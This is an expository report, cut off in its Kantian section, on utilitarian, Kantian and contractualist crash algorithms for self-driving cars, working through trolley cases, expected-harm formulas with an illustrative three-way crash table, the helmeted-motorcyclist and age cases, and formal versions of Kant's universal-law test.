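# Utilitarian, Kantian and contractualist algorithms for self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes

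## The choice a car must make when harm cannot be avoided

A self-driving car tracks the people and vehicles around it with sensors, and its software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. Such cars may crash less often than human drivers do, but they cannot avoid every collision. Occasionally they will face an unavoidable-harm case, in which every manoeuvre still open to the car puts at least one person at serious risk. What the car does then depends on software that people wrote beforehand. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) uses the term "moral design problem" for the question of which values that software should reflect. Philosophers and engineers have answered it with decision procedures that draw on utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism.

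Better engineering makes unavoidable harm rarer but does not eliminate it. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes an automated car waiting at a traffic signal, surrounded by queued vehicles, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not avoid some kind of collision. Handing control back to a person seldom helps. American highway guidance, which Goodall cites, allows a driver 200 to 400 metres at 100 km/h, or roughly seven to fourteen seconds, to take in an unusual situation and react, and a crash can come with far less warning.

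Automated cars have already killed people. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) lists several crashes, including one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in such a crash. Nyholm mentions these crashes to remind readers that the subject is serious, not as examples of dilemmas.

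### From a runaway tram to a car

Most writers on the subject start from an example that is older than the technology. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) examined the view that one may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may not aim at. She compared two cases. In one, a judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, a pilot whose aeroplane is about to crash can steer towards a less inhabited area. To make the numbers match, she then replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent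 man.

Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to aid them. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to aid five, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid. Foot used the tram as the easy case to help explain harder ones.

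Thomson (1985) made the trolley case a problem in its own right in *The Trolley Problem*. She compared the driver with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs, and granted that Foot's account dealt well with both. She then supposed that the driver has fainted and that a bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto the side track, where it would kill one person. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, he would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought that he may throw it. She gave the name "trolley problem" to the question of why he may do so when the surgeon may not operate.

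A self-driving car is more like Foot's trolley driver than Thomson's bystander, because a car that continues straight drives into whoever is ahead of it. Thomson remarked that the trolley company makes its driver responsible for the safety of the passengers and anyone else the trolley might harm, and that description fits a carmaker fairly well.

Nyholm traces the comparison with self-driving vehicles to 1996, when Frances Kamm, a leading writer on the trolley problem, imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to programme it either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if it ran into pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discussed trolley cases involving driverless trains in 2009. By 2015, the philosopher Patrick Lin was writing that the thought experiment might now occur in the real world, newspapers had taken up the idea, and a group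 of psychologists and economists had begun the surveys that grew into the Moral Machine, a website that presented such dilemmas to millions of people.

### A choice made in advance, by others, for many cars

Wallach and Allen wrote of machines making "split-second decisions". Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, find the phrase misleading because the morally important decision comes earlier, when people plan how the car will respond. The car may seem to decide during a crash, but it is only carrying out their plan. Goodall puts the time between the decision and the crash at months or years. This is one of several reasons Nyholm and Smids doubt that trolley cases are the right model for crashes, but the point about timing holds whichever model one prefers.

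Nobody expects a driver with half a second to react to weigh lives well, and if we judge the driver afterwards, we take that into account. A design team lacks this excuse because it has time to calculate and consult, and the people it puts at risk can fairly ask for its reasons. Kauppinen observes in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that programming lets us put principles for distributing risk into effect beforehand, whereas we could once use ethics only to assess decisions made in the heat of the moment. This change may also affect which principle is apt. Nyholm and Smids note that minimising the statistically expected number of deaths can seem a more fitting aim for someone planning ahead than for someone judging what a frightened driver did.

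The planning also involves many people, most of whom will be nowhere near the crash. Nyholm and Smids mention citizens, lawyers, ethicists, engineers, risk assessors and manufacturers, who have to negotiate a solution and may raise any consideration they think relevant. Some writers would let each car's owner choose instead. Nyholm and Smids reply that society would first have to agree to give owners that right, and that cars with different crash settings would be harder to coordinate and so less safe. Finally, the same program runs in every car of a model, so the manufacturer is setting a policy rather than making a single decision as a driver would, and it does so before anyone can say who will be the passenger and who the pedestrian.

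Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving came close to recommending that planners decline to choose. In a 2017 rule quoted by Schäffner (2020) in *Between Real World and Thought Experiment*, it stated that a decision between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, and that nobody can standardise such decisions or programme them in a way that is beyond ethical question. That may be true, but *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) points out that a car facing an unavoidable accident will react in some way, whether its makers provided for the case or left the outcome to its general control software. The commission's rule is a reason for modesty about any crash procedure, but it does not remove the need for one.

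### The problem as a table

An unavoidable-harm case consists of a set *M* of manoeuvres that the car can still perform, a set *N* of people whom they affect, and, for each person *i* in *N* and each manoeuvre *m* in *M*, the probability *p*(*i*, *m*) that *i* survives if the car performs *m*. These probabilities form a table with a row for each manoeuvre and a column for each person. A decision procedure is a function that takes such a table and returns either one manoeuvre or a lottery over manoeuvres, in which the car picks one at random with specified probabilities.

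Keeling defines what he calls a collision optimisation algorithm a little more loosely, as a function from cases to the set of acts that the car may permissibly perform. If that set contains several manoeuvres, something else has to choose among them, and if it is empty, the algorithm gives no guidance.

The probabilities come from the standard model of decision under risk, which Keeling also sets out. The software cannot determine which of several possible worlds is the actual one. In one, a pedestrian leaps clear, and in another the pedestrian freezes. The software assigns each world a degree of belief, or credence, and *p*(*i*, *m*) is the sum of its credences in the worlds where person *i* survives manoeuvre *m*. Goodall's best-known example needs these probabilities because one of the car's options has an uncertain outcome. A bus veers into the path of an automated car on a two-lane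 bridge. The car can go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past, which ends well if the bus corrects its course but very badly if, as is more likely, it does not.

A table of survival chances does not show nonfatal injuries, who caused the danger, or whether the car steered into a victim or failed to steer away. It also does not show whether the people in one group would live or die together. Any procedure that uses such facts needs them as further input.

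This report applies all the procedures to one example, adapted from a case that the business ethicist Tobey Scharding devised for a Kantian algorithm. A car with one passenger cannot stop in time. If it goes straight, it hits four pedestrians. If it swerves left, it hits one pedestrian. If it swerves right, it hits a stalled, empty truck and endangers its own passenger. In the CERTAIN version, whoever bears the impact dies and everyone else lives. In the RISK version, each person has some chance of survival under each manoeuvre. The RISK figures are invented for illustration.

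| Version | Manoeuvre | Each of the four pedestrians ahead | Lone pedestrian on the left | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTAIN | Straight | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CERTAIN | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CERTAIN | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RISK | Straight | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| RISK | Left | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| RISK | Right | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

If the car could only choose between four deaths and one, the case would mostly test whether the number of deaths matters. The third option adds a question that numbers cannot settle. In the CERTAIN version, going left or right kills one person either way, and the question is whether that person should be a bystander or the passenger, who chose to ride in the car. In the RISK version, each pedestrian ahead would be more likely to survive being hit than the lone pedestrian or the passenger would be to survive a crash, but going ahead puts four people at risk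 instead of one.

### Three moral theories

Utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill onwards, hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with each person's well-being counting equally. A car applying this view would follow the harm-minimising rule and choose the manoeuvre with the lowest expected total harm. Goodall wrote down a primitive version, which multiplies the severity of each possible outcome of a trajectory by its probability and adds up the products. Estimating the probabilities is the main technical difficulty, while the main moral difficulty is putting death, injury and property damage on one scale of severity. The rule also depends on aggregation, the adding up of harms across different people, which the other two theories question.

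Immanuel Kant judged the morality of an act by the principle behind it, which he called a maxim. A maxim states an action, its purpose and often its circumstances, as in "I will swerve in order to save my passenger when my brakes fail". Under the universal-law test, one may act on a maxim only if one can will it as a law for everyone without contradiction. Kant's mere-means principle forbids treating a person only as an instrument for someone's ends. Thomson used her own cases to show what this second principle might mean. A surgeon who would save five patients with a healthy man's organs needs that man's body, and the patients would die if he vanished. A bystander who saves five people by turning a trolley onto a side track does not need the man standing there, since the five would still be saved if he vanished. Neither of Kant's formulas refers to the number of people an act saves. A maxim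 also cannot be derived from a table of probabilities, so a Kantian procedure for cars must first settle whose maxim to test and how to word it.

Contractualists look for principles that people could agree to, or could not fairly refuse. John Rawls asked which rules people would choose in the original position, an imagined bargain in which nobody knows who they will turn out to be. In the three-way case, the bargainers would not know whether they were the passenger, the lone pedestrian or one of the four. T. M. Scanlon also required principles to be justifiable to the people they affect, but he did not assume that those people are ignorant of who they are. A principle fails his test of reasonable rejection if someone affected has a stronger objection to it than others have to its alternatives. Scanlon compares these objections one person at a time, so the same complaint from four people does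 not simply count as one complaint four times as strong.

### What a procedure has to deliver

Even an attractive moral theory is of little use to a car unless it gives an answer. If a test permits all three manoeuvres, or forbids all three, the car goes wherever its ordinary control software happens to send it, and the theory has no effect. The answer must also be defensible to people other than those it saves. Somebody will die because of the rule, and its makers should be able to tell that person's family why a different rule would have been worse.

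The last requirement is that the answer rest on information a car could have. Nyholm and Smids list what the software would have to estimate when an oncoming truck threatens five passengers and the car can escape only by swerving onto a pavement with an elderly man on it: the truck's weight and its speed at impact, how slippery the road is, whether the passengers are wearing seat belts, and whether the man will step aside. Face recognition might give his approximate age but is unlikely to show his state of health. Keeling doubts that a car could be certain even of how many people the collision involves, and considers the problem decisive against procedures meant to run inside the car exactly as written.

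Keeling responds with a distinction familiar from utilitarian ethics, between a decision procedure, which is a method of deliberation, and a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right. One can accept a criterion without deliberating by it. A utilitarian, for example, may think that people do more good by cultivating gratitude and beneficence than by calculating. Similarly, engineers might still learn what matters from a theory that fails as an algorithm, and could apply it to ordinary design decisions, such as how hard a car brakes near a crossing when it is unclear whether a pedestrian will step out.

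## The utilitarian procedure: minimise expected harm

The harm-minimising rule reduces the table of survival chances to one number for each manoeuvre. Suppose that manoeuvre *m* could leave person *i* with any of several outcomes *k*, such as death, a serious injury or no injury. If *q*(*k*, *i*, *m*) is the probability of an outcome and *s*(*k*) its severity, the expected harm of the manoeuvre is

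*H*(*m*) = Σᵢ Σₖ *q*(*k*, *i*, *m*) × *s*(*k*)

and the car performs the manoeuvre with the lowest *H*. The formula is Goodall's, except that it adds up harm person by person and leaves out property damage.

If only deaths count, and every death has a severity of 1, the inner sum is simply the person's chance of dying, 1 − *p*(*i*, *m*), and *H*(*m*) is the expected number of deaths. The RISK version of the three-way case then gives these totals:

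| Manoeuvre | Four pedestrians ahead | Lone pedestrian | Passenger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 × 0.60 = 2.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.42 |
| Left | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Right | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The car goes left because the four moderate risks ahead add up to more than the lone pedestrian's high risk. Going left and going right differ by only 0.06 expected deaths.

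In the CERTAIN version, the total harm is 4 for going straight and 1 for going either left or right. The rule excludes going straight but ranks left and right equally, so even a utilitarian car needs a tie-breaker. Counting property damage would send it left, because going right also damages a truck, but that would be a poor justification to offer the lone pedestrian's family. The car could instead choose at random. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, finds this troubling because it leaves a choice between lives to chance when there may be reasons to prefer one. A utilitarian can be less troubled, because neither choice is a mistake if both are equally harmful. Exact ties will also be rare once the car works with estimated probabilities.

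### The case for the rule

Utilitarians give equal weight to everyone involved, whether they bought the car or were crossing the road. In Lin's example, a car on a narrow cliff road meets a school bus carrying 28 children and a driver. If a collision would give each of the 30 people involved a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected toll is ten deaths. Driving off the cliff would kill only the car's occupant. A utilitarian car would therefore drive off the cliff, and would do so whenever the average chance of death in a collision exceeded one in thirty. Anyone who rejects that answer has to justify putting one person's safety above ten expected deaths.

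The rule would also minimise expected deaths across all the cars that follow it, provided the estimates are sound and the rule does not change which emergencies arise. Some contractarians defend the same rule from self-interest, arguing that people who do not know their place in a future crash would want the best odds of surviving it.

Simulations of ordinary traffic give impartiality some support. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran 683 scenarios with a planner that could minimise the car's own risk, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average lowered the risk cost for each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. Minimising only the risk to others had the worst total, because it put so much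 risk on the car. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the percentages may not carry over to real roads.

A third advantage is that the rule ranks every manoeuvre by expected harm, so one always ranks lowest or several tie for lowest. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) point out that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no way to choose once every trajectory is likely to hurt someone.

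Engineers like the rule because it resembles what their software already does. A motion planner generates many candidate trajectories, calculates a cost for each from factors such as comfort, progress and risk, and carries out the one with the lowest cost. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) adds a utilitarian term to an existing cost function. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, include a term that averages the risks to all detected road users. In the three-way case, this would divide every total by six and leave the order unchanged. When no acceptable trajectory remains, their planner considers only risk.

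The rule is easy to build, but that is no evidence that it is right, and few designers use it alone. Geisslinger and colleagues add terms for equality, for the worst-off person and for responsibility, because a low total harm can still be very unevenly distributed. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) also combines average risk with equality and worst-case terms in the cost function used to train its driving software.

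### Goodall's early objections

When Goodall published his analysis in 2014, he knew of no earlier research on how a highly automated car should crash. He examined the two approaches that come most naturally to engineers, giving the car rules to follow and giving it a quantity to minimise.

For rules, he used the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A car that followed this law literally could not brake hard, because that might give its occupants whiplash. It might not even leave the driveway, since entering traffic carries some risk. Programmers could keep adding exceptions, but new road designs and freak accidents would keep creating situations the exceptions didn't cover, and somebody would need the moral authority to settle each case.

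The behaviour of a car that minimises damage depends on how its makers measure damage, and Goodall thought the obvious measures led to unacceptable choices. If the car used insurance estimates in dollars, it would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If injury were likely, it would hit the one with the better safety rating, and so target people who had paid for protection.

Goodall concluded that neither approach was adequate alone, and he made harm minimisation the first phase of a three-phase plan. In this phase, the car would follow a few widely accepted priorities: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users take priority. Where these rules conflicted or did not cover the situation, the car should brake and evade. In the second phase, software would learn from people's ratings of simulated and recorded crashes, within the limits set by the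 first. In the third, the software would explain its decisions in ordinary language.

Since then, researchers have built working planners and replaced insurance costs with models of bodily injury, which solves the cheaper-car problem. Goodall's other worries remain in some form, even for someone who accepts that lives may be added up and that steering into a person is no worse than failing to steer away.

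### What to count as harm

The severity function *s* can measure harm in very different ways. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, reject money as a common scale because trading human lives against property would conflict with the German ethics commission's guidelines and with human dignity. They also question quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the person's health, because that measure systematically favours the young and healthy. They propose estimating injury from physical quantities instead, chiefly the kinetic energy of the impact.

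Their 2022 planner turns this idea into a formula. For a collision between road users A and B, with masses *m* and speeds *v* that meet at an angle α, the change in A's speed is

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2 *v*_A *v*_B cos α)

A 1,500 kg car that hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h changes the pedestrian's speed by about 48 km/h and its own by little more than 2 km/h. A curve fitted to American crash records converts the speed change and the area of impact into a harm score, defined as the probability of a serious or worse injury (MAIS3+). There are separate versions of the curve for people inside vehicles and people outside them. Geisslinger and colleagues chose a single threshold to avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

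The choice of harm measure can change where the car goes. Suppose, in the RISK version, that the lone pedestrian would be seriously injured if hit but not killed, while the passenger, protected by a seat belt and airbags, would either die or escape serious injury. If a serious injury counts as a fraction *w* of a death, the total for going left rises to 0.79 + 0.30*w*, while the total for going right stays at 0.85. The car therefore goes right if a serious injury counts for more than a fifth of a death. Under a MAIS3+ measure, which counts death and serious injury equally, the totals are 1.09 and 0.85, so the car goes right.

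Counting life-years can also reverse the answer. If the lone pedestrian is a child with 70 years to live, the passenger has 10 and each of the four has 40, the expected loss is about 51 life-years from going left and about 10 from going right.

The best reply is that any theory that gives weight to injuries has to compare them somehow, and a formula at least opens the comparison to public argument. Designers can also test how much the choice of measure affects the result. Going straight is the worst option under all of these measures, so the only dispute is whether to go left or right. But that choice depends entirely on the measure, and the instruction to minimise harm cannot determine which measure is correct.

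### The helmeted motorcyclist

If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet, the harm-minimising rule directs the car at the helmeted rider, because the helmet improves that rider's chances. Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, cites American figures showing that a helmet reduces the risk of death by at least 22 per cent and of brain injury by at least 41 per cent. Lin objects that the rule penalises riders for a responsible decision and may encourage some of them to ride without helmets. Buyers might avoid cars with a reputation for safety for the same reason. Reason's *Applied Philosophy*, a magazine article on the case, adds that riders without helmets would then suffer more injuries in other, more likely accidents, and that a manufacturer could not expect to keep its algorithm secret, especially once someone sued.

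The incentive to ride without a helmet is probably weaker than it looks. A helmet protects its wearer in every crash, but it makes the wearer the preferred target only when an automated car has to choose between two riders. If the other rider is always bareheaded, a rider who also goes without a helmet creates a tie, and the car still hits that rider half the time. On Gurney's figure of 22 per cent, going without would then reduce the rider's overall risk of death only if these forced choices were more than about 79 per cent as common as all the rider's other crashes combined. Nothing suggests that they would be anywhere near that common. Some riders might still misjudge the odds, and a utilitarian would have to count the resulting injuries against the rule.

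Even if nobody changed their behaviour, the choice would seem unfair, and this part of the objection is harder to answer. One remedy is to withhold the information about helmets. The harm model of Geisslinger and colleagues uses only mass, speed, angle and area of impact, so its estimates would not depend on whether a rider wore a helmet. But withholding the information can lead to more deaths. If the bareheaded rider had a 50 per cent chance of dying and the helmeted rider 39 per cent, choosing between them by a coin toss would cause about one more death in every eighteen such cases than always hitting the helmeted rider. A utilitarian can justify those extra deaths only by pointing to a benefit elsewhere, such as public trust. Someone who would accept them for fairness alone has added a value that the formula does not contain.

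### Age and health

Goodall also cites crash research on traits that, unlike helmet use, people cannot change. In comparable crashes, a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could recognise and use such traits would estimate harm more accurately, though Goodall expects many people to find this disturbing.

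Age can affect the calculation in two opposing ways. An older person's frailty is a reason to spare them if the car counts deaths, but if it counts life-years, they also have fewer years to lose. Suppose the 70-year-old has 15 years left and the 20-year-old has 60. Even at three times the risk of death, the older driver's expected loss is smaller (3 × 15 = 45, against 60), so the car would spare the younger driver. A designer who includes age to improve accuracy therefore has to decide whether the car should minimise deaths or lost life-years.

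Professional codes and law point towards leaving age out of the harm calculation. Lin imagines a car that must strike either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, and argues that choosing by age would violate the anti-discrimination pledge binding members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires systems to reduce harm but forbids them to weight lives by personal characteristics.

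A utilitarian can accept this as a sensible policy, because estimates of a stranger's age and health would often be wrong and people might reasonably resent cars that appraised them. But removing the field from the software may not be enough. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that machine-learning systems can pick up correlations with gender, age or health from their data and put more risk on some groups, even if nobody wrote a rule telling them to.

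### Errors in the estimates

The numbers that go into the calculation are inexact. A car often cannot count the people in another vehicle or see whether they are wearing seat belts, and according to the 2021 paper by Geisslinger and colleagues, it also cannot predict whether a crash will kill someone or injure them seriously. Proxies for harm, such as safety ratings and vehicle class, may also conflict. Gurney compares a 2015 Mercedes saloon, which has excellent safety ratings, with a 2011 Jeep that scored poorly on several tests but belongs to a class of vehicle that generally withstands more force. It is unclear which driver would be hurt less if the self-driving car hit their vehicle.

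In the three-way case, small errors in the estimates can change the choice between left and right. If the passenger's true chance of surviving the truck collision were 0.27 instead of 0.20, going right would cause 0.78 expected deaths and become the better choice. Going straight would become the best option only if each of the four pedestrians had a survival chance above 0.80, twice the estimate. This is somewhat reassuring for a utilitarian, because small errors change the answer only when the options are nearly equal, and a wrong choice then adds little expected harm.

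Systematic errors are more serious. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, notes that sensors detect small people, such as children, less reliably. The car leaves an undetected child out of its total expected harm, and may swerve towards the child because that side of the road looks empty.

Because of this uncertainty, some writers favour braking. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that, given what a car can know, braking in a straight line is always the least risky response. Hölzer would also make braking the default, because swerving exposes people to dangers the car may be unable to assess. Lin replies that hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or in front of a tailgater, and Geisslinger and colleagues add that Davnall's argument fails when the obstacles are at different distances.

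A defender of the rule can accept all of this. Braking straight ahead is one of the available manoeuvres, and if the risks of swerving are poorly understood, swerving should have a higher expected harm. Where Davnall and Hölzer are right, the harm-minimising car brakes. But this reply works only if the software accounts accurately for its own uncertainty. If it underestimated that uncertainty, the car would follow the rule perfectly and still swerve when it should have braked.

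### Single crashes and general policies

So far the car has treated each emergency separately. An act utilitarian reasons this way, holding that the right act is the one with the best consequences on that occasion. A rule utilitarian asks which rule would have the best consequences if people generally followed it. That question suits a manufacturer, because its software will run in many cars at once and become known to the public.

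The difference is easy to state formally. Let *n*(*c*, *π*) be how often emergencies of type *c* occur under policy *π*, and let *H*(*π*, *c*) be the expected harm in each. The total harm of the policy is

*W*(*π*) = Σ꜀ *n*(*c*, *π*) × *H*(*π*, *c*)

The two versions agree if the policy does not affect how often each emergency occurs, because minimising harm in each case then also minimises the total. They can differ if people respond to the policy, for instance by giving up helmets, stepping in front of cars they know will stop, or refusing to buy the cars.

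Geisslinger and colleagues account for careless pedestrians with a responsibility term, which discounts the risk to people who created the danger but never reduces it to zero. If the four pedestrians in the three-way case had run into the road illegally, the car would still go left unless the discount exceeded about 69 per cent. No one knows whether such discounts would make pedestrians more careful. Geisslinger and colleagues left the term out of their tests in 2,000 simulated scenarios because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

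The effect on sales could be much larger. Gurney imagines a car that protects only itself and hits a baby carriage instead of a loaded shopping cart because the carriage would damage it less. He suggests that the public reaction to such a crash could delay automated cars, and that this delay could cause far more deaths than the crash did. Rules that make buyers uneasy could have a similar effect. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warning that regulation might increase casualties by "postponing the adoption of a safer technology".

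An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that, over some distance, there would be 100 deaths if humans drove all the cars and 50 if all the cars were automated. If 60 per cent of traffic is automated, the total is 70 deaths. A stricter harm-minimising policy lowers the automated figure from 50 to 49, but it puts off enough buyers to reduce the automated share to 55 per cent. The total then rises to about 72, even though the policy reduces harm in emergencies.

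Rule utilitarians can therefore depart from the simple formula. They can exclude helmets and age from the inputs if doing so preserves trust, and they can settle the tie in the CERTAIN version by asking whether favouring passengers or bystanders would have better effects across all cars. But the same reasoning might justify a car that protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, simply because people would otherwise refuse to buy it. Pedestrians would then face extra risk because other people are selfish, which is an awkward result for a theory whose initial appeal was its impartiality.

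How large a concession the argument justifies depends on what buyers will tolerate. Participants in a survey by Krügel and Uhl were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the necessary concession may be small. A government could also require every manufacturer to use the same impartial rule, so that no buyer could choose a car that favours its occupants. Some people would then keep driving themselves.

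## Kant's universal-law test as a formal constraint

Kant's universal-law test, like rule utilitarianism, starts from an imagined world in which everyone follows a given rule. A rule utilitarian adds up the harm in that world, while a Kantian looks for a contradiction in it. John Stuart Mill doubted that Kant had found any contradictions, and complained that Kant shows only that nobody would choose the consequences if everyone adopted an immoral rule (quoted in Korsgaard 1985, *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*). If Mill was right, a Kantian car would be a rule-utilitarian car. Several researchers have since written the test out in formal logic, which makes it easier to see where a contradiction arises and which assumptions it depends on.

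### How the test works

The agent first states a maxim. In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money plans to get it by promising to repay a loan, although he knows he cannot. He then imagines a world in which everyone who needs money does the same, as if by a law of nature. Finally, he asks whether he can will that world and also will to act on his maxim in it, regardless of whether he would enjoy living there. He cannot, because lenders in that world would not believe promises to repay, so his own promise would not get him the money.

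Kant held that a maxim can fail the universal-law test in two ways. Commentators call the failure a contradiction in conception when nobody can conceive of the maxim as a universal law, and the standard example is making a false promise. They call it a contradiction in the will when people can conceive of the maxim as a universal law but cannot consistently will it. The maxim of never helping others fails in this second way. A world where nobody helped anyone could exist, but a person with any aims will sometimes need help to achieve them.

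In the *Groundwork*, Kant linked contradictions in conception to strict duties and contradictions in the will to wider ones, which leave some choice about when and how much to do. A programmer can implement a strict duty by excluding an action. A wide duty to help others is harder to program, because someone has to decide how often a car should stop for a stranded motorist.

### What counts as a contradiction

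Kant's wording supports at least three readings of "contradiction", and Korsgaard tests each on difficult cases. On the logical reading, an immoral action becomes inconceivable once everyone performs it. This fits false promises, because promising would die out if everyone abused it, but it does not fit killing. If every mother resolved to kill any child who cried more than average at night, so that she could sleep, killing would still be possible. Paul Dietrichson, who defended the logical reading, treated a similar case as a contradiction in the will, but Korsgaard replies that this would put the duty not to kill a child in the wrong category.

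On the teleological reading, a maxim fails the test if it would conflict with natural purposes as a universal law. Kant argued against suicide this way. He held that self-love exists to preserve life, so a law of nature that made people kill themselves out of self-love would contradict itself. But someone who wants to die has no commitment to that purpose and can will that both it and the instinct disappear.

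Korsgaard prefers the practical reading, on which the contradiction lies in defeating one's own purpose. The borrower wants to get money by making a promise, but he also wills a world in which promises do not get anyone money. The test therefore rules out actions that work only because most people do not perform them. This reading also explains why some violence is wrong. If everyone who wanted a job murdered a rival to get it, each murderer would become a target and could not hold the job securely.

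This partly answers Mill. The consequences of universal adoption count against a maxim only if they defeat a purpose the agent already has, or one that any rational agent must have. Harm to other people does not by itself produce a contradiction. It also answers Hegel's objection that a world without property or promises contains no contradiction. Such a world is consistent, but a borrower who promises falsely is trying to use promises while willing a world where they don't work. F. H. Bradley argued that the test would forbid helping the poor, since universal help would abolish poverty. But someone who helps the poor wants to relieve their need, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose.

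Korsgaard acknowledges that the practical reading has gaps. Someone who kills out of hatred wants only the victim's death, and universal killing would not prevent that. Stapleford (2007) argues in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. Kleingeld (2017) points out in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that most accounts drop the word "simultaneously" from Kant's formula. On her account, a person must be able to will a maxim as their own and, simultaneously, as a universal law. The borrower wills to get money by a false promise and also wills a law under which nobody can do so, which is a contradiction in the ordinary sense of willing something and its opposite.

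The false promise fails the test under all these readings. They differ more on physical violence, which is closer to the problem a self-driving car faces. A car that steers into someone will injure them no matter how many other cars do the same.

### A condition that designers can check

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, turn the test into a condition on what they call an action plan, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. A plan satisfies their generalisation principle if and only if

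◇ₐ *P*( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | the agent whose plan is under test |
| *C*(*a*) | the agent's reasons for acting, taken together, hold |
| *A*(*a*) | the agent performs the action |
| *C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*) | agent *x* takes those reasons to justify the action |
| ∀*x* | for every agent *x* |
| ∧ | and |
| *P*(*S*) | it is physically possible for *S* to be true |
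| ◇ₐ *S* | agent *a* can rationally believe *S* |

In words, the agent must be able to believe rationally that it is possible for everyone with these reasons to perform the action while the agent's own reasons still hold and the agent performs it too. The arrow means that the agent regards the reasons as justifying the action, not that they logically imply it, so two people can do the same thing under different plans.

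The reasons should be the most general ones that the agent takes to justify the action. Someone who steals a watch from a shop display may do so because he wants an item on display and can get away with taking it. It doesn't matter that the item is a watch. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan would fail.

Their driving example is an ambulance that uses its siren and lights on every trip. The reason, *C*₃(*a*), is that the ambulance can reach its destination sooner with siren and lights. The action, *A*₂(*a*), is to use them. Substituting these into the principle gives what Kim and colleagues call a test proposition:

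◇ₐ *P*( ∀*x* (*C*₃(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*₂(*x*)) ∧ *C*₃(*a*) ∧ *A*₂(*a*) )

If every ambulance used its siren whenever this saved time, drivers would hear sirens on routine trips as well as in emergencies. Suppose evidence shows that most drivers would then ignore them. The siren would no longer speed up the ambulance, so *C*₃(*a*) would be false. The plan fails because the proposition requires *C*₃(*a*) to remain true while everyone follows the plan. A plan to use the siren only when a patient's life is in danger would pass, as long as drivers still gave way when every ambulance followed it.

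In this example, Kim and colleagues use ethical theory to identify the proposition that has to be true, and surveys or machine learning to help determine whether it is true. They separate these tasks to avoid inferring what a machine ought to do from what people do. A system trained on the habits of ambulance drivers who abused their sirens, for instance, would learn to abuse them too.

### Autonomy first, utility last

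Kim and colleagues add a principle of autonomy. An agent should not adopt a plan that clearly conflicts with another person's ethical plan unless that person has given informed consent. The plan of agent *a* is consistent with that of agent *b*, whose reasons are *C*′ and whose action is *A*′, when

◇ₐ *P*( *A*(*a*) ∧ *A*′(*b*) ) ∨ ¬◇ₐ *P*( *C*(*a*) ∧ *C*′(*b*) )

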